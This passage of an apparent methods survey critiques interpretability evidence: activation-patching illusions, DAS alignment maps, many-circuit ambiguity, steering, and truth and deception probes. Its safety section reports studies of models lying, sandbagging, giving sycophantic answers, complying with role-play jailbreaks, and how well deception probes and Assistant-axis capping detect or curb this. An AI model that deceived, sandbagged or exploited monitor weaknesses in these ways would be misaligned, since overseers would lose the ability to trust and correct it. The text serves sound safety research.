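| Patch | Direction in the layer-8 MLP | Direction in the residual stream |
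|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. (No direction there is disconnected from every later layer, so they removed the part that three important attention heads don't read.)

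They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Because the search also succeeds on random weights, its success on the trained weights is poor evidence that they contain a mechanism.

Researchers can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing one layer's weights, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. The same mathematics helps explain why this works, since the edit can create a new pathway. Its success therefore doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

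### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but regard this as a fact about distributed representations.

Wu and colleagues' main objection is that deleting the disconnected part also makes good directions fail. They applied this test to the tiny network's third hidden value, which produces the entire output. Patching from 5 into 1 then raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full effect. The effect was that small because the vector left after the deletion was shorter than length 1. They say that rescaling it would make the problem worse, but the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. The patch along the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because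 the network has a single output and removing the disconnected part leaves both directions pointing along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in the tiny network, but an MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this problem.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual stream, and they interpret the 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so a patch that shifts the model's preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that the experiment on facts fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just make the model return one particular answer and probably wouldn't work for other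 facts.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what the MLP contains. In the tiny network, one can also say that (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both carry the input and that their effects on the output cancel until one of them is patched. Both sides accept that this description is mathematically valid. Makelov and colleagues think real networks are unlikely to contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports them, because training could not have produced such cancellation in those weights.

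Whether a successful intervention is enough evidence depends on the purpose of the explanation. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for control even if the network doesn't normally use it, but a claim about how the network normally works also requires evidence that the network uses that direction without the intervention.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often searches exploit unused pathways. They added pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off after an intervention showed whether the intervention had depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In models with the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successful interventions on this task got most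 of their effect from the added pathways.

The problem seems much rarer without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so the true figures could be higher.

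### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the order in which two names occur, and trains an alignment map φ that assigns some coordinates of φ(h) to that variable. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between two runs, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If φ is a rotation, this is patching along one or more directions.

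Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

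The first two assumptions explain most of the result. If each input produces a unique activation, φ can in effect act as a lookup table from activations to the variable's values. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return whatever activation makes the later layers give the required answer, so the map performs all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler network, also with random weights, the best map exceeded 80 percent accuracy on a task that compares pairs of vectors.

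Two results from Sutter and colleagues suggest how to limit the problem. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, so the map had partly memorised the names. When they allowed only linear maps, accuracy followed the model's real ability more closely as the model trained. They admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Restricting the map involves the same trade-off as restricting a probe, except that the flexible part, the map, now determines the intervention.

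### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations may fit even with strict limits on the search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

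As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

The count includes every working circuit, so a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting the smallest ones. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can do such a count for a large language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

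Explanations can multiply for two different reasons. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between them. The other is overdetermination, where the network really has several pathways and each is sufficient by itself. Suppose two components, A and B, both contain the language of a text, and the model replies in that language:

| Experiment | The model uses only A | Either A or B is sufficient |
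|---|---|---|
| Probe each component | Finds the language in both | Finds the language in both |
| Remove A | Wrong language | No change |
| Remove B | No change | No change |
| Remove both | Wrong language | Wrong language |

The probes can't distinguish the two cases, but removing A can. In the second case, however, a researcher who removed only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither component matters. This happens in real models, where other components can compensate for a missing one.

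For underspecification, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the kinds of explanation researchers allow, for example by penalising complexity. For overdetermination, it recommends more targeted interventions, such as removing components together. If two pathways are both real, more data of the same kind won't reduce them to one, and an accurate explanation includes both.

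### What makes an intervention informative?

An intervention is most convincing when the proposed mechanism predicts more than a single change in the answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a list of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at this bit's token as if the bit had the opposite value, but left the written text unchanged.

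If the model computes from this activation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. On new problems where the edited and original states led to different results, it did so 80 percent of the time under one set of rules and 91 percent under another. Edits in random subspaces with the same number of dimensions succeeded about 2 percent of the time. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit was not just pushing the model towards a fixed answer. However, Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write out its state, so models without this training may not store one as accessibly.

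They got a different result with ordinary steering, which they used to make Qwen change verbs to the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations with and without a correct demonstration of the task. Vectors of that typical length had little effect. Inserting the model's own activation from a correct demonstration at that layer alone had less than 2 percent of the effect of inserting its activations at that layer and all remaining ones. The steering worked, but not by recreating the model's usual state at that layer.

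A push that large might change the output whatever its direction, so the comparison should use random vectors of the same length, as the study of negation did. Random vectors alone may be too weak a control. Llama responded selectively to the task's own vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. The effect should also be specific to the concept. If a vector for Spanish also makes the model answer in French or lose the meaning of the sentence, it is weak evidence for a representation of Spanish.

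Researchers should also fit the direction on some inputs and test it on others with different names and wording, as Makelov and colleagues did for the sentences about Mary and John. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much the search can achieve when there is no learned structure to find. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because later layers can bypass an MLP but not the residual stream at the chosen token.

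Finally, the edited activations should stay within the range the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions leave this range, and mentions patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Leaving the range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. In the tiny network, the misleading patch set the second hidden value, which is otherwise always 0, to 2.

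A straight path between two normal activations can also leave the normal range. If the months lie on a circle, the midpoint between January and July is near the centre, where there are no months. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares straight-line steering with steering along the curve that the activations form.

Checking the range of activations only at the edited layer can miss interventions that succeed through the wrong pathway. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations at that layer than other successful ones. A better check was to hold later neurons within the ranges they have when the model gives the same answer normally, then see how much of the effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1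 is perfect, this check identified successes through the planted pathway with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the check did better in some models, but none was reliable in all four.

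## How far does evidence about AI safety rest on these choices?

Researchers have proposed reading a model's activations to detect lies that nobody could recognise from the text. They have also proposed using activations to tell when a chatbot is drifting out of its usual helpful character, so that its developer could push it back. Part of the evidence for these uses comes from PCA plots and cosine similarities.

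### Plots of true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and ran PCA on the residual stream at the final punctuation mark. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated on the first two components. This suggests that these models have a truth direction, which a lie detector could use.

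Marks and Tegmark had written the statements so that little except their truth varied within each dataset. This matters because PCA selects directions by variance. Suppose half the statements are true, truth shifts the activation by 4 along one direction, and the scatter within each group has standard deviation 1. The variance along that direction is then 1 + 2² = 5. If no other direction has a larger variance, truth is the first component. But if topic and sentence length add perpendicular directions with variances of 9 and 8, truth becomes the third component, which a plot of the first two doesn't show. A classifier that uses the truth direction would still be right about 98 percent of the time.

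*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) reports this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. True and false statements about cities were almost perfectly separated by layer 14, but in two sets of more varied claims, the true and false points overlapped at every layer. Probes trained on simple statements still carried over to the varied claims, so the overlap doesn't mean the information was missing. The model also judged 97 percent of simple affirmative statements correctly but only about 75 percent of the varied ones, so even a plot that perfectly separated the claims it judged true from those it judged false would mix true and false claims.

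Long and colleagues also told the model to answer incorrectly, and a probe could still predict its answer. They conclude that the model keeps the factual signal when it lies. But their probes predicted the answer the model was told to give, using the activation just before it wrote "True" or "False", so they could have been detecting the word it was about to write.

A plot can also make one truth direction look like two. In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found that statements containing "not" separated along an axis roughly perpendicular to the one for ordinary statements. They suggest that the model represents both truth and close association, such as that between Beijing and China. Association goes with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. If t is the vector for truth and a the vector for association, the two axes are t +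 a and t − a, and

(t + a)·(t − a) = ‖t‖² − ‖a‖².

The axes are therefore perpendicular whenever t and a have equal lengths, even though both contain t. They point in nearly opposite directions when association is stronger and nearly align when truth is stronger. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in the same model, with the axes opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers. Training a probe on both kinds of statement helps cancel a.

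They also changed activations along the truth direction and made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence that the direction matters than the plots are. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why such a direction might form. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the current passage is accurate. Their one-layer transformer first memorised facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

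### Looking for truth without labels

Probes need labelled examples, which people can't provide for questions they can't answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to avoid this. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and trains a probe p to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from setting both to one half. The hope was that few features other than knowledge would satisfy these conditions.

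Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, satisfies both conditions. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero. A linear probe may be unable to represent a given h, but with fewer than about d/2 questions in d dimensions, it can usually fit any property that some questions have and others lack.

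They then tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA and k-means found which word was present, and their accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50 percent. CCS also found the word from many of its random starting points.

The PCA method uses the difference between the activations for x⁺ and x⁻, which cancels anything that shifts both equally but doesn't remove every distraction. "Banana" appeared in both texts of a pair, so any equal shift it caused would have cancelled. It must also have changed how the model represented the difference between "positive" and "negative".

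In a more realistic test, each prompt gave the opinion of a character named Alice, and the methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt called Alice an expert whom everyone copies, so the model had some reason to treat that opinion as the answer. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. But a lie detector would have the same problem if a user's beliefs were more prominent in the activations than the truth.

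These results show that anyone who searches for a model's most prominent feature needs separate evidence of what that feature represents. They don't show that models lack a representation of truth. The methods worked well on the unmodified reviews, and the PCA plot of the modified ones still showed sentiment as a weaker division.

### Do truth and deception probes work on new kinds of lie?

Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

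Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other kinds. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there is a direction that covers every case, even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it.

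They also tested cases where the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on these cases scored 0.28 on ordinary truth, but reversing its predictions gives 0.72, as one might expect if it had learned factual truth with the labels switched.

The choice of similarity measure changes what these probes seem to have in common. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained 56 percent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. Ying and colleagues got 98 percent with

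cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on that data, so the whole expression is simply the correlation between their scores. Probe B was trained on the same kind of data and is nearly perfect there, so a probe that agrees with it must also do well. The 98 percent is therefore close to guaranteed, and doesn't explain why some probes transfer. It does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that a model has two separate notions of truth.

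In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions also depend on the layer, appear in later layers for reasoning tasks than for factual ones, and change when the prompt asks the model to judge correctness.

Deception probes have similar limits. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm whether it had engaged in insider trading, 0.706 on reports about such trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on the test sets' own examples scored 0.87 to 0.95 using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play data, so those components did contain information for detecting deception in the test sets.

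Yoo and Skapars then used labelled test examples to choose 8 to 15 of these components, while still training the probe on role-play. AUROC rose to 0.929 for the reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse on both, so the directions most visible in a PCA plot are not necessarily the ones a monitor should use. When a language model chose components by reading their most extreme examples, without test data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662, a large improvement for one kind of deception and a small one for the other.

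A test on new topics may still be too easy. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on lies about geography, perfectly detected lies about science and history. All the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

### Do better reasoning and safety pull in opposite directions?

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, make a safety claim that depends directly on a cosine. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. It did not rise in a 14-billion-parameter model or in two models from other families.

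To explain the increase, they computed two directions at each layer. The safety direction is the average activation after a refusal minus the average after the start of a harmful answer. The reasoning direction is the average for correct solutions minus the average for incorrect ones. In the 3B model, the whitened cosine between them fell from +0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30, then rose to −0.03 at the last layer. In the 7B model, it fell from +0.26 to −0.75 near the last layer. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes activations away from safe behaviour.

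That conclusion requires the ordinary cosine, which they do not report. If the reasoning direction R and the safety direction S are vectors of length 1, moving an activation one unit along R changes its position along S by R·S, which is their ordinary cosine. The whitened cosine can have the opposite sign. In the earlier example of rescaled coordinates, (3, 1) and (3, −1) had an ordinary cosine of 0.8 but a whitened cosine of −0.6.

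Zhu and colleagues also estimated the covariance for whitening from only 600 activations, which can vary in at most 599 directions, while 3B has 2,048 dimensions. In the other 1,449 dimensions the estimated variance is zero. To make the covariance invertible, they added 0.001 to the variance in every direction, so whitening gives those 1,449 dimensions a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with variance 1. At these weights, if 1 percent of a vector's squared length lies in the unsampled dimensions, that part counts about ten times as much as the rest. The 600 activations came from the ends of prompts and the two directions from the ends of responses, so the directions probably lie partly in the unsampled dimensions. The reported cosines may therefore mostly describe dimensions for which they had no data.

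What the two directions represent is also uncertain. Every refusal used the same sentence, so the safety direction may partly represent its wording. Zhu and colleagues describe the correct solutions as reference answers and the incorrect ones as the model's own, which would mix correctness with authorship. (Their sample counts would also fit a comparison between the model's own right and wrong answers, which would avoid this problem.)

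Their other evidence has mixed value. In the 3B model, among prompts whose harmfulness score changed after fine-tuning, the change had a rank correlation of 0.475 with movement along the safety direction. They take this to mean that harmfulness rises with movement away from safety. But they define movement towards refusal as positive, so the correlation means that harmfulness rises with movement towards refusal, unless they calculated the change as the score before fine-tuning minus the score after.

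Zhu and colleagues also retrained the models with a penalty on movement along the safety direction, and the harmful share fell to 10.0 percent in the 3B model and 11.3 percent in the 7B model. In the 7B model, long reasoning fell from 60 to 18 percent of responses, but 42 percent of the responses that still used it were harmful, compared with 39 percent before. The penalty seems to have worked there mainly by stopping the model from reasoning at length. In the 3B model, 181 of the 270 responses counted as refusals were repetitive loops, and 56 of those contained some harmful content. The harmful share also varied erratically with the size of the penalty. It was 7.7 percent with the weakest penalty and 18.0 percent with one ten times as strong. A penalty along a random direction would help show whether the safety direction itself matters.

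### Noise and shared wording in cosines

Two directions can have a low cosine simply because the researcher used too few examples. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed directions for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety from pairs of stories, such as one about honesty and one about deception. With eight stories on each side, the directions classified new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. But two directions for the same concept, computed from different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories on each side, the cosine was above 0.99.

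This agreement limits every other cosine. If two directions have a true cosine c, and repeated estimates of each agree at r₁ and r₂, the measured cosine is about

c√(r₁r₂),

provided that the noise is independent. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.43, even two identical concepts would measure 0.43. A good classifier is therefore no guarantee that its direction is precise enough to compare with others.

Shared wording can make directions from different domains look alike. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an early version of its analysis used the same style contrast, formal against casual, in every domain. This made the style directions nearly identical across domains, for reasons unrelated to the question under study. The final version uses twelve different contrasts.

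Two directions can affect the same behaviour even when the cosine between them is low and accurately measured. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), directions for roles such as "skeptic" steer sycophancy about as well as a direction built specifically for it, although their cosines with that direction are all below 0.17 in absolute value. A developer who looked only at the cosines might wrongly assume that changing one of these roles would leave sycophancy unaffected.

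### The Assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, provides the most detailed map of a model's possible characters. It builds on earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes these vectors as a summary of a model's representations rather than a full account of the mechanism.

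Lu and colleagues prompted three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. They averaged the activations over each role's responses and ran PCA on the averages. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant. The models' default Assistant character lay almost at the end of this component but was less extreme on the next nine. The roles' positions on the first component were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92, but the third component differed considerably between models.

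The way Lu and colleagues averaged responses probably strengthened this pattern. They used a language model to classify each response as either fully adopting the role or still identifying as an AI. If a role had enough responses of both kinds, they included a separate average for each kind. Their PCA used 377 to 463 averages, so at least 102 roles appeared twice, once in a more Assistant-like version. Including both versions adds variation in the property that the first component seems to measure. Running PCA on only the averages for fully adopted roles would show how much this strengthened the pattern.

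Four to 19 components explained 70 percent of the variance among the role averages, which Lu and colleagues call fairly low-dimensional. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, cites this as a good sign that personas form a structured space. But averaging up to 1,200 responses removes most of the variation within a role. In ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance. The low dimensionality therefore describes average roles and is weak evidence about how many distinct characters a model can have.

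The main interventions don't depend on the PCA map. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the average default activation minus the average over fully adopted roles. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer. They recommend this definition because the first component might represent something else in another model.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim human experiences or invent a new name. Steering towards it made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks, prompts that here tried to get around a model's safety training by giving it a harmful persona. These jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without steering.

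Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler method, activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

If h·v is 3 and τ is 5, the rule adds 2v, but if h·v is 6, it changes nothing. In two of the models, the best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The layers and threshold were chosen using these same measures, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. In replayed conversations, capping also stopped a model from encouraging a simulated user's delusions and suicidal thoughts.

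This is good evidence that the axis can control behaviour, but a low position on it is not necessarily dangerous. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many roles, the correlation between a response's position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude.

A steering experiment can also overstate the importance of an axis, because adding any vector with a high cosine similarity to the axis moves the activation along it, whether or not the model's later layers respond. *Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how far 40 random features move the activation, predicting that movement from their cosine similarities with the axis, and counting only movement beyond the prediction.

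### One axis or 31?

Lu and colleagues computed the axis only in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed it in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. They conclude that the model has no single representation of the Assistant.

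Noise doesn't explain the low value for Swahili. Two independent Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, and two independent English axes had a cosine of 0.969. By the formula above, the true cosine between the Swahili and English axes is about 0.378/√(0.886 × 0.969), or 0.41.

The axes' effects on behaviour were much more alike than their cosines would lead one to expect. Yoo and colleagues tested a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave harmful help 51 percent of the time. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 23 percent, with no significant difference between the English axis and each language's own. When they steered away from the Assistant, the language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one. The axes therefore seem to share most of what matters for this jailbreak, so the claim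 of separate representations is too strong.

The capping threshold is a more practical problem, because the model's ordinary Assistant activations in all 30 other languages fell below the threshold set for English. Capping at that threshold would shift even normal responses, most of all in the languages with the least text. A developer could probably reuse the English direction but would need to set the threshold separately for each language.

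## What checks should a geometric finding pass before it counts as evidence?

No single check is enough, because a finding can go wrong in several unrelated ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four:

- Estimation error: the result would change with other data, random seeds or settings, or it comes from running many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. A researcher who considers only circles will report the best-fitting circle for points that lie on no circle.
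- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the 85 perfect circuits in a network with six hidden neurons.
- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by presenting a successful probe as proof that the network computes the concept.

More data reduce estimation error but do little about the other three. Null models expose many mismatches. If several explanations fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them, not just the one the method returned. It also asks researchers to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain it is, which null models it beats and how far the claim extends. For a geometric finding, these recommendations suggest the following order of work.

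### Step 1: Write down the claim and what would refute it

"The model represents deception" could mean that a classifier can detect deceptive prompts, that their activations form a separate group, or that the model uses the difference. Each version requires a different measurement. A researcher who chooses a version after seeing the results tends to pick the one that best fits them. A safer approach is to state the exact claim, name a result that would count against it, and set aside part of the data before plotting anything.

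Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, noticed that networks that solve physics equations seemed to encode the individual terms of those equations. They registered five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. For one term, a linear probe explained 99 percent of the variance, against 15 percent for comparison networks.

This is also the time to look for simpler differences between the groups, such as length, wording or a single dominant coordinate. If deceptive prompts are longer than honest ones, shuffling the labels later won't reveal the problem, because it breaks the labels' link with length as well as with deception.

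### Step 2: Confirm the pattern in the full space

Projections can create gaps and curves, so a researcher should confirm any plotted pattern by measuring the original activations. If the plot shows a gap, the researcher can check whether activations on opposite sides of it are near neighbours in the full space. If the plot shows a curve, activations that are farther apart along it should also be farther apart in the full space.

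A more direct test of a claim that two labelled groups are separate is to find the direction that best separates them in one half of the data, project the other half onto it, and check whether the combined distribution has two peaks. For two equally large normal groups with the same spread, it has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two, a classifier can be right 84 percent of the time and have an AUROC of 0.92, so a probe can work well on data that have no gap.

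Fitting an alternative shape to the same activations helps researchers detect when they have assumed the wrong one. If a model with a gradual spread predicts held-out activations as well as a model with two groups does, the researcher should report both models.

### Step 3: Choose a null model for each rival explanation

A null model removes one property and keeps others. If the pattern survives, the properties that remain are enough to produce it.

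| Question | Null model | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Do the labels fit the pattern better than chance? | Shuffled labels | A simpler property that goes with the labels, or a pattern already present in the input |
| Is this direction special? | Random directions of the same length | A related concept with a similar direction |
| Did training add anything? | Untrained networks of the same design | That training added something else, such as sensitivity to word frequency |
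| Which layers contribute? | Partly reinitialised networks, for example trained embeddings with random layers | That the random layers simply damaged the information |
| Does the finding depend on individual coordinates? | Rotated activations | Any artefact of Euclidean distances or cosines, which a rotation leaves unchanged |
| Is there structure beyond the mean and covariance? | Simulated normal data with the same covariance | Skewed or heavy-tailed data without groups |

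Rotation is the easiest of these checks to misuse. PCA plots and k-means groups depend only on distances, which rotation preserves, so they come out the same whether or not the pattern is real. Rotating activations is useful for testing claims about single coordinates, such as that one neuron responds to one concept.

Shuffled labels are often too weak a baseline. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares networks with each other and reports that even an untrained one scored above every shuffled version, so it also compares trained networks with the untrained one. Patil and colleagues rejected shuffling because their physical quantities vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every quantity passed the shuffled test easily. They used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls instead.

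A permutation test can be more informative when it shuffles only within groups. Holmström and colleagues found that one measure of shared representations had a correlation of 0.84 with how well 21 models transferred skills between languages. The p-value was 0.0001 when they shuffled the transfer scores among all the models, but rose to 0.41 when they shuffled only within model families. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences between families. Having few models in each family limits the restricted test, but another measure still passed it, with p = 0.014.

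The right shuffle also depends on the measure. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles the labels to test classifier accuracy. To test whether directions line up across conditions, it shuffles the coordinates separately for each condition, which keeps the values but destroys any alignment.

A number can mislead without a comparison, and simulated data with the same covariance can provide one. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) estimated the local number of dimensions of two sets of 300-dimensional word embeddings at 26 to 27. The estimates for simulated normal data with the same covariance were 61 to 71, although those data filled all 300 dimensions. Without this comparison, an estimate of 65 for the embeddings could have been mistaken for evidence of low-dimensional structure, but the actual estimates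 were well below the range for normal data.

To find the source of the difference, Quigley trained new embeddings on Wikipedia text, both intact and with its words shuffled. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, and it removed at least 87 percent of the difference, so most of the structure depends on which words occur together. The results were less clear on a second measure, which is how much the neighbours of nearby points overlap. Real embeddings scored higher than the simulated data, but for one training method, shuffled text reproduced 91 percent of the excess, apparently through a different mechanism.

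The covariance-matched null fails in two common situations. The first is when there are no more samples than dimensions, because the estimated covariance then confines the simulated data to too small a space. Mixing in the same amount of variance in every direction fixes this but makes the simulated data rounder than the real data. The second is when one coordinate dominates. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) drew random directions with the covariance of real activations from Qwen2.5-7B, where one coordinate held 59 percent of the variance. Nearly all the random directions pointed along that coordinate, and the 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.995, which almost no real similarity could exceed. Standardising the coordinates first raised the effective number of dimensions from about 1 to 39.

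### Step 4: Rerun the whole analysis on every null

The Monte Carlo p-value already used to compare probes on trained and randomised networks, p = (1 + b) / (B + 1), applies to any analysis that the researcher can repeat on null data sets. Here B is the number of null data sets, and b is the number of those that give a result at least as large as the real one. If the real result were just another draw from the null model, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results, so its chance of being the largest would be 1/(B + 1). With B = 20 and no null result as large as the real one, p = 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A single null result that large would raise p to 2/21, or 0.095.

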